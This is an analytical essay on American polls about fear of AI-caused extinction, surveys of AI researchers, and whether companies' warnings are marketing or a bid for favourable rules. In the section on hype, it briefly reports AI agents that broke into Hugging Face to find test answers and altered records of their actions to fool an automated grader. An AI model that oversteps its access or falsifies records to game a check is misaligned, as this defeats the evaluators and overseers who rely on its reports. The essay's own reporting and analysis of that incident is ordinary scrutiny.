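None of the four pollsters in the table above asked about extinction in the same words before and after the September warnings, so the difference between YouGov's 45% in the spring and Quinnipiac's 73% in September does not show that the warnings made more people afraid. Answers to the more general questions that pollsters did repeat in the same words changed little. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The share telling Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, and the September poll had a margin of error of three points. Fear of extinction could still have risen while these general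 attitudes barely changed.

All of these polls are of Americans, who may be more worried about AI than most people. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries its question about concern and excitement. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans were. The question doesn't measure fear of extinction, but the differences are a good reason not to assume that American figures apply worldwide.

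### Income, education, age and sex

If this were an elite worry, it should be more common among people with money and degrees. YouGov's spring 2026 tables allow a rough test. The figures below combine "very" with "somewhat" concerned, and "not very" with "not at all" concerned. Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Group | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Not concerned | Not sure |
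|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Women | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| Aged 18–29 | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Aged 30–44 | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Aged 45–64 | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| No college degree | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| College degree | 43% | 48% | 10% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 49% | 32% | 20% |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| $100,000 or more | 43% | 46% | 11% |

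Concern is spread evenly. The largest gap in the first column between groups of the same kind is six points, between the poorest and richest households, and samples of this size could easily produce a gap of less than about ten points by chance. Differences are larger in the second column, where almost half of graduates were unconcerned, compared with a third of people without a degree. The income groups differ in much the same way. Richer and better-educated Americans seem about as likely as others to worry but considerably more likely to reject the worry, while poorer and less educated people are more often unsure.

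This counts against the idea that only well-off people fear AI. But it isn't evidence about the very rich, because a household earning $100,000 a year has far less money than Silicon Valley's elite, and an ordinary poll includes too few billionaires to analyse.

The income pattern is reversed on a different question. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 21% of people in the richest households picked robots or AI, compared with 15% in the poorest. Again, the gap is too small to support a conclusion. Men (16%) and women (17%) picked robots or AI at almost the same rate, and the published table has no figures by education.

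Young people seem more negative than older people about AI in general, but the evidence on whether they worry more about extinction is mixed. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. By spring 2026 the figures were 43% and 44%. The samples in each age group were small, but chance alone probably doesn't explain changes of 17 and 14 points in opposite directions. When asked about likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 21% of under-30s picked AI, compared with 11% of over-65s. The Associated Press also found more concern about the pace of AI among under-30s than among people over 60.

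Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people either. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Some of that difference must come from age, since young people were more worried and probably used AI more. Future of Life Institute (2025), from the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter, found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to consider its risks a good reason not to build superhuman systems. But the institute measured knowledge partly by whether people knew that AI can deceive humans and resist being shut down. People who had followed the warnings about AI would score well on that measure, so the result may partly show that they found the warnings convincing.

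The other 2026 polls offer less detail. The Argument reserves its full tables for paying subscribers. The Blaze asked Politico for the age, sex and income of its poll's respondents and got no reply by its deadline, but it did report that Trump and Harris voters gave fairly similar answers.

### How 27%, 63% and 73% can all be right

Suppose a voter thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will someday destroy humanity. In The Argument's June poll, she says extinction isn't likely, because one in five is less than even. In Politico's September poll, she says the risk is moderate, and two weeks later she tells Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned. Her view hasn't changed, but she is part of the unworried majority in the first poll and the worried majority in the other two.

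Most of the gap between The Argument's 27% and Politico's 63% could come from voters like her. Politico's figure is 17% if it counts only people who think destruction almost certain, 37% if it also includes those who see a significant risk, and 63% if it also includes those who see a moderate risk. The Argument's 27% is between the first two, roughly where one would expect "likely" to fall. The two polls could therefore reflect the same opinions, even though they were taken more than three months apart and The Argument sampled registered voters while Politico sampled all adults.

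YouGov's 45% and Quinnipiac's 73% both count people who were very or somewhat concerned, so the gap between them needs another explanation. Part of it comes from undecided respondents, since 18% of YouGov's sample were not sure, while Quinnipiac's figures leave only 2% without an answer. Among people who took a side, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, which reduces the gap from 28 points to about 20.

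Wording must account for some of the rest. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI will end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems could potentially threaten human survival. Threatening survival is less severe than ending the human race, and "could potentially" weakens the claim further. Quinnipiac's question also didn't specify whether the threat would come from AI itself or from people using it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 73% may have been thinking of a dictator or terrorist using AI, rather than the loss of control that Coxon and Evan Hubinger warned about.

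Mentioning a danger can also create some of the concern that a pollster then measures. In April 2023, 43% of YouGov's sample said they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Later in the same poll, 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that nuclear war will end humanity also fears that something will. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when a specific event seems more probable than the general one that includes it, presumably because the specific event is easier to picture. People also readily say they are "concerned". In March 2026, six months before its question about survival, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general.

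Answers also depend on the time period a poll specifies. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. In that survey, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. YouGov asked about extinction the same month without specifying a period, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. The two polls used different samples and scales, so only the increase from 9% to 22% isolates the effect of the deadline. That effect is large, and the 2026 polls gave no deadline.

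Telling people who supports or opposes a pause in AI development made little difference to their answers. YouGov split its second sample of April 2023 into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause. The first group got only the question, the second was also told about the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and the third was told about both those leaders and their critics. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. In a Rethink Priorities survey that also presented both sides but offered a neutral option, 51% supported a pause and 20% chose to stay neutral. The available answers may therefore have affected support more than the arguments did.

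The timing of the polls may also have affected their results. Politico's poll began five days after Coxon's resignation, and 69% of the Reuters and Ipsos sample had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. So much alarming news probably affected some people. But thresholds, wording and undecided respondents could alone account for most of the differences between these polls, and no comparison among them isolates the effect of the news.

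### Thinking it likely and caring about it

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, although 27% thought extinction likely. Pollsters use the term "salience" for how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues.

According to Jain, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who both expected extinction and listed AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% listed AI. Rounding makes these figures rough, but they suggest that voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading political issue. Most of the voters who listed AI must have had something other than extinction in mind.

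Jain's headline goes too far in saying that the quarter "don't care". Someone who can't afford their rent and can pick only two concerns may care about many others. But most people who sincerely believed that a new technology would probably kill their children would surely put it in their top two. Many of the 27% must mean something looser by "likely", be thinking of a very distant future, or not have thought about what their belief implies.

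Three years earlier, Rethink Priorities had pointed out that people who are "concerned" about extinction may think it probable, think it would be very bad, or feel anxious about it. So it asked separately how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. Seventy-two percent worried a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Expecting AI to do more harm than good overall predicted worry better than expecting extinction did. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction, and that people may also feel they can do something about job loss.

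Human extinction from AI also ranks below other dangers in polls. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the erosion of privacy and 45% about the replacement of human jobs, but only 18% about the end of the human race. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. In an August 2025 poll that let people pick three causes, AI came fifth with 16%, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid.

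AI could become a higher priority for voters. Jain compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt the Republican Party until the Supreme Court overturned it, and opinion then moved fast. The comparison is reasonable, but it holds only if something happens that voters can see. With extinction, an event large enough to change everyone's priorities might come too late for the change to help much.

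### Answers made up on the spot

People often answer questions they have never considered. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents about a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion. Rethink Priorities calls such answers pseudo-opinions and warns that questions about AI risk may produce them because the subject is complicated and new to most people.

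Two polls from early 2023 show how much such answers can vary. Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and a few months later Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations between good and harm, and the two samples were different, but neither difference seems likely to have produced such a large gap if most people had a settled view. Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines.

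The public has had more time to think since then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. But the Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that only about half of Americans had thought about its long-term impact with any frequency. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race, yet only 14% expected it to be better than professionals at running a business in ten years, and 28% expected it to be better at scientific research. These answers can be consistent, since a person may fear a danger that is several decades away, or fear what people will do with less capable AI. But the main argument that AI could cause extinction involves systems that are better than people at nearly everything, and most of the public doesn't seem to expect those soon.

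The share of people who say they are concerned can stay the same while individuals change their answers, so YouGov's steady 45% or 46% doesn't prove that people's opinions are settled. If everyone in the country answered by tossing a coin, about half would say they were concerned in every poll, but it would be a different half each time. To find out whether opinions are settled, a pollster would have to ask the same people again some months later and see how many gave the same answer.

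People may also hide their real opinions. Rethink Priorities considered whether some kept quiet about extinction for fear of "appearing unhinged", and others exaggerated for fear of appearing naive. To test this, it asked people to guess how many Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people are more honest about others than about themselves. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said so themselves. The gap could mean that some people hid their views or that people are bad at guessing what the country thinks, and Rethink Priorities did not claim to know which.

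People outside the tech elite still worry. Even by the strictest measure in the 2026 polls, 17% of Americans told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But the weakness of the answers does cast doubt on campaigners' claim that a majority of the public is on their side. Most people agree that the danger exists when a pollster raises it, but very few bring it up themselves.

### What AI researchers think

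Someone who sees AI risk as an elite concern could argue that the public picked up the worry from films and famous technologists, and that we should instead ask the thousands of AI researchers who are neither rich nor famous. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals to take a survey, and 2,778 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

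The article is mostly about the survey's critics, who are themselves AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that some of them told people to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Estimates of danger made under that assumption are higher than estimates made without it. A researcher who thought there was a 50% chance that anyone would ever build such a machine, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if they did, would put the overall danger from it at 2.5%. Dietterich also doubted that many respondents do a careful risk analysis before answering, and he is surely right.

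Tim van Erven, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the questions and came to wish he hadn't, because they didn't cover how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply than junior ones who were keen to be heard. Others objected that AI Impacts has received funding from effective altruists. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI extinction risk, and that her colleagues' views were more varied than people assume.

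The low response rate is the most serious of these problems. About 86% of the researchers invited didn't take part, and some, like Dietterich, stayed away because they disliked the premise. Even if everyone who didn't respond would have put the danger below 5%, about 7% of those invited, or around 1,400 published researchers, still put it at 5% or higher. The true share is probably much higher than 7% and may well be lower than half.

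Researchers are also prone to the same mistakes as everyone else. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) gave different versions of the question to different people. The median answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or disempowerment, and 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by humans failing to control AI. The second can't be more probable, because it is one way for the first to happen. This is the conjunction fallacy again, among people who work with probability professionally. It suggests that respondents meant "5%" as something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and that the figure isn't a reliable measurement.

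In April 2026 Nature reported on another survey, in which only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as a main worry. This survey and Grace's can be cited for opposite claims about whether the field is alarmed, but their results are compatible, for the same reason that 27% of voters could think extinction likely while 6% put AI among their top issues. Grace's survey measured how probable researchers thought a catastrophe was, and the later one measured what worried them most. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction some day may sensibly name disinformation instead if she thinks AI is already flooding the internet with it, which would put her in both the half in Grace's survey and the 97% in the later one.

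This evidence better supports a narrower form of the elite claim, that people who consider extinction the most important thing about AI are a small minority among researchers and, judging by the polls, among the public. That is consistent with both Grossman's complaint that a small group dominates the industry's thinking about safety and the suspicion that donors have given that group more prominence than its size warrants. But the half of Grace's respondents who gave at least 5% could think the group might be right without belonging to it or liking it.

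## Are the warnings a sales pitch or a bid for favourable rules?

Even people who accept that the worry is widespread may distrust the companies that voice it. Some see the warnings as advertising, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful, and investors and customers want the most powerful product. Others accuse the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules to their own advantage. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes both accusations and adds that fear is an easy way to get attention.

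The two accusations don't fit together very well. A company that only wanted publicity would warn loudly and then oppose any law strict enough to slow it down, but a company that wanted protection from competitors would need such a law to pass.

### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was thinking of academics and journalists who believe a company's boasts and then object to what they describe. For example, social media firms told advertisers they could steer what people buy, and critics repeated the claim as an accusation without checking whether it was true.

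The critics Vinsel described were outsiders who advertised a product by accident. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies Vinsel's term to the companies' own staff. He argues that a technology powerful enough to kill everyone also seems to deserve an enormous share of society's money. He says he believes Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith. But he argues that the risk also lets conscientious people justify the work, because they can tell themselves that they must build AI before worse people do.

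A warning is hype only if it exaggerates, so Seymour also needs to show that the danger is inflated. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his account, researchers call its regular behaviour a "goal" because that helps them predict it, then start treating the goal as a real cause that could generate further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of the article, explains how he applies this argument to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had connected its models to tools and loosened their restrictions for a test, so he thinks the programs only did what people had set them up to do.

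That seems too generous to the programs. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which is also hostile to the companies, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, then altered the records of their actions to trick the automated grader. A program can do damage by behaving as though it had desires, even if Seymour is right that these agents wanted nothing.

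In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, responds to Coxon's insistence that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. He argues that the risk can be real and the warning can still help to sell AI, "intentional or not", because someone who believes that AI could end civilisation will easily believe that it can answer office emails. Undark suggests that talk of AI's power also makes businesses and governments afraid of being left behind.

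The main objection is that warning people about a product's dangers is a terrible way to sell it. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman whose microwave cooks perfectly, paralyses the whole family and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, compares the warnings to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. These analogies are imperfect because the ability that makes an AI system dangerous may also make it useful, whereas a fire risk only makes a truck worse. A closer comparison might be a sports car that its maker calls too fast for most drivers.

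The pitch also depends on the audience. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which one would also expect in commercials for office software. So the accusation that the warnings are a sales pitch is more plausible if the pitch is aimed at investors, who may accept a small risk to everyone in return for a share of the profits.

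### Fear as a way to get favourable rules

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for the capture accusation in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983 to explain why some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers supported the bans because they made money selling alcohol to people who couldn't buy it legally.

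In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and free, openly available models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. He also suspects that many apparent Baptists are bootleggers, because universities and campaign groups pay them to raise the alarm. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm invests in start-ups that strict rules might harm. Yandle's theory is about who supports a law, so it leaves open whether the original Baptists were right about alcohol.

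In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Anthropic had recently endorsed one of these laws, California's SB 53, which makes developers of the most capable models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Dario Amodei replied that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer for SB 53, because a law is unlikely to hurt start-ups much if its main duties don't apply to them. Sacks could still argue that later laws would be broader.

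Sacks returned to the subject after Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI development. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending they need to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Townhall's best evidence is Amodei's remark that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government mediated or enabled talks between companies. Competitors who agree on how fast to improve their products, even for a good reason, may well be breaking competition law. Vice President JD Vance has similar suspicions, and The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* reports him asking why the largest companies want the government to regulate them.

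Townhall also argues that audits favour large firms because they cost about the same whatever a company's size. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, so a compulsory audit costing $50 million (an invented figure) would take about 0.3% of that. The same audit would take half the money of a start-up that had raised $100 million. The cost of legal liability for harm instead rises with the damage a product does, and Townhall complains that Amodei's essay doesn't mention liability.

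Critics are also suspicious of the proposed auditors. Amodei named METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, as the kind of group that should work inside the companies. The American Conservative says that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It adds that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic's associates would end up controlling AI development across the United States.

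These connections are a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose and pay the evaluators, but they don't show that METR has gone easy on Anthropic. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was frank, but the agents belonged to Anthropic's main competitor, so the report doesn't settle whether METR is lenient with Anthropic.

Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (October 2026) points towards an explanation that doesn't require a deliberate scheme. It observes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, which it calls the "REL nexus", are everywhere among both the people developing AI and the people warning about it. If one social circle supplies both groups, companies will warn about their own products because they hired people who already believed the warnings. But members of that circle may also trust one another too much and write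 rules that only their friends can enforce.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called both accusations "clearly false" in October 2026. He has long been part of the rationalist community and shares the worry, but he has also criticised the companies. In 2023 he compared an OpenAI statement about the dangers of AI to ExxonMobil promising to care about the climate while it kept drilling.

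Alexander first argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites the survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, then Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both began raising the alarm in 2023. He also cites people who left the companies. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research non-profit, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

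The argument is strong, though Alexander overstates some of the evidence. He says over half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, but the median answer to the plainer version of that question was 5%. He describes Hinton as unaffiliated, though Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. The former employees may also have learned their views inside the companies or in the same social circle. Still, an advertising plot can't explain why they keep giving the warnings after they leave.

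Alexander's second argument is that the heads of the AI companies were worried about AI before they had AI companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not yet work in tech, took part in a long discussion about AI risk strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Alexander also cites Elon Musk's 2014 remark about summoning the demon. He says that Musk had no AI ventures at the time, but Musk had invested in DeepMind.

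These dates make it very unlikely that any of the three men invented the fear to sell a product. They are weaker evidence about why the men repeat it now, because someone can hold a belief for years and then find a use for it. Altman's 2015 post shows how a belief can also serve the person who holds it. He wrote that, ideally, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and by the end of the year he was running a laboratory that he presumably counted among the good guys.

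Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that wanted favourable rules would be taking a huge gamble by telling voters that its product might kill them. The events of 2026 give his argument some support. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the September warnings with a bill for a cabinet-level agency to police AI, and his proposed ban on superintelligence would not help Anthropic. But companies sometimes adopt foolish plans, and a plan that backfired in 2026 might have looked clever in 2023.

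### Executives who play the risk down

Many of the richest and most powerful people in the AI industry have argued against warnings about extinction, though one would expect most of the industry to issue them if they were good for business. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in 2017 that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios about AI were being "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own AI company, has called the idea of AI taking over the world ridiculous. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and complained that Amodei thought it so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

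Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called efforts to prevent AI from replacing humans "speciesist". It also quotes Richard Sutton, an AI pioneer who once worked at Google DeepMind, saying that biological extinction is "not the point" if intelligence carries on without us.

Companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls how American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies have a new strategy of flooding the debate with possible future risks. He may be right, but if denying a danger and announcing it both count as corporate strategy, we can infer very little about a company's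 motives from its warnings.

The silence of most big firms is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives, because the companies have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and would lose sales if AI development slowed. Meta has given away many of its models, a practice that strict rules might forbid. Anthropic keeps its models private and has built its brand on safety, so someone who suspects regulatory capture would expect it to ask for rules.

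### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict different things, at least roughly.

| Evidence | If the warnings are advertising | If the companies want protective rules | If the speakers mean it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | More warnings before fundraising | More while lawmakers are drafting bills | More after new signs of danger |
| Cost to the speaker | Very little | Some, but more for competitors | Sometimes a lot |
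| Share prices and valuations | Rise after warnings | Rise when helpful rules look likely | No particular pattern |
| Share offerings | Danger is prominent in the pitch | The pitch welcomes regulation | Danger appears even where it puts buyers off |
| Lobbying | Against strict rules | For rules that small firms can't afford | For rules that bind the company itself |

The timing of the warnings is almost useless as evidence of motive. The New Republic claims that AI leaders commonly issue ominous warnings and then raise enormous sums, and it found the weeks before Anthropic's share offering a curious time for them. But these companies raise money often. Anthropic announced large funding rounds in March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026, so any warning in that period came within about three months of one. The September 2026 warnings also came soon after the Hugging Face attack and shortly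 before an election, so their timing fits all three explanations.

Valuations are more informative. The New Republic put Anthropic's projected value at $2 trillion the week Coxon resigned. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers still thought a fair value was up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered that estimate to about $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Anthropic listed two weeks later at about $1.5 trillion, and its shares rose 17% on the first day.

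So investors' estimates fell during two months of constant news about extinction, apparently because of financial accounts and market conditions. They might have fallen further without the warnings. Some evidence also suggests that alarming stories about AI hurt share prices. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a scenario in which AI agents disrupt the whole economy by 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #157*, thought it had pushed the stock market down, although most of the shares soon recovered. Investors may react differently to talk of extinction than to a scenario about economic disruption.

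Anthropic's prospectus is a better test, because that is where the company speaks most directly to investors. In it, Anthropic says that AI could pose existential risks. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that the risk section takes up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. But in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out that long lists of risks are common in such filings. Many of the risks Anthropic lists are mundane, such as losing key staff.

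In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, plays the danger down, and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If extinction excited investors as much as the advertising theory says, it would be strange to play it down in a document written for them. Company lawyers may have insisted on dull language, but they would also have wanted to disclose any serious danger, so caution alone doesn't explain the filing's treatment of the risk. The founders' letter does present Anthropic as existing largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers, so the filing uses safety, if not extinction, as a selling point.

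Some people lose much more than others by speaking out. Coxon gave up his chance of shares by leaving when he did. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz argues that companies discourage their current staff from discussing extinction, which would make no sense if they were using it for marketing. But Seymour describes Hubinger's post as officially sanctioned. Both could be right, since a company may tolerate a few spokesmen and prefer everyone else to keep quiet, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to control what its employees say.

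Anthropic's founders have become extremely rich while warning about AI. They sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, for about $1.9 billion at the offer price, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stakes at nearly $150 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes simple greed a less likely motive. They still have a conflict of interest, because a founder who wants to give away a fortune needs the company to do well.

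The companies differ more clearly in their lobbying. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. OpenAI meanwhile lobbied to soften the European Union's AI law, and in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that Google and Meta also criticised. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. This record fits fairly well with the theory that the warnings are advertising, although Altman could have changed his mind.

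Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53. Amodei's latest proposals would let the government block his own company from training a model. This record is consistent with either sincerity or an attempt at regulatory capture. In autumn 2026, a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which makes the record harder to interpret. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes the draft as similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. Companies often lobby by supporting regulation in public and asking for a milder version in private, but someone who sincerely wanted a law to pass might also offer Congress a milder one.

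### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, and released only a small version of it. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. These harms were much less serious than extinction, but journalists reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. By the time it released the full model in November, two graduate students had built a copy, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

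The timing is consistent with the advertising theory, because OpenAI announced its profit-making arm the next month and Microsoft invested in July. The staged release is also consistent with sincerity, because OpenAI released a little, looked for harm and then released more, as a cautious laboratory would. Nothing in the public record of the release itself favours one explanation over the other.

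Alexander says that Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, constantly told colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release. Alexander also quotes the New Yorker's account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley recalls that when he presented a plan for avoiding an arms race, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" This is one man's recollection of an argument, but if it is accurate, Brockman saw safety and fundraising as competing priorities, and nobody in the room seems to have thought that fear was the way to raise money.

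People now tell the GPT-2 story mainly as a joke about a company that was afraid of a harmless program. OpenAI did overestimate a danger, or at least prepared for one that didn't arrive. But this doesn't show that the warning was a publicity stunt, because an honest mistake would have ended the same way.

### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to large companies, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to several dozen other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

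Altman called this "fear-based marketing", although his own company had done something similar with GPT-2. AISLE, a security start-up with its own AI product, reported that small, cheap models could spot several of the same flaws. But AISLE had shown those models the relevant pieces of code, and finding the right piece among millions of lines is much of the work. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* criticises Anthropic but doesn't accuse it of faking, and says Anthropic's executives seem finally to have scared themselves.

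An independent test made the Mythos case different from GPT-2's. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no earlier model had managed. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that no one was defending the simulated network, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Even so, the government testers, who had no product to sell, confirmed that the model was unusually capable.

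The announcement was still excellent advertising. It presented Anthropic's model as the best and brought in many of the world's largest companies as users. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would have to pay. Investors took the claims seriously too. Shares in several cybersecurity companies had fallen in late March, when news of the model leaked. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, but this may have cost it less than it seemed, because such a large model would have been expensive to run for everyone. On the evidence available, the danger was at least partly real and Anthropic benefited from announcing it, as Serazio would predict.

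### How a sincere warning can pay

The belief that AI could be extremely dangerous depends on the belief that it will be extremely powerful, which is also the main reason to invest in it. Someone who holds both beliefs has an obvious reason to start an AI company, and investors have an obvious reason to fund it. People who think AI is overrated rarely do either. So the industry would include many wealthy people who are sincerely alarmed about AI even if nobody had ever used the risk of extinction as marketing.

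Safety work can also improve the product. Reboot argues that people who set out to prevent human extinction have mostly been solving the older problem of building something people will pay for. A chatbot that follows instructions and refuses to insult its users is safer and much easier to sell. In The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile critic accepts that most of the people he calls doomers are sincere, but thinks Anthropic offers a "commercially useful" version of their belief.

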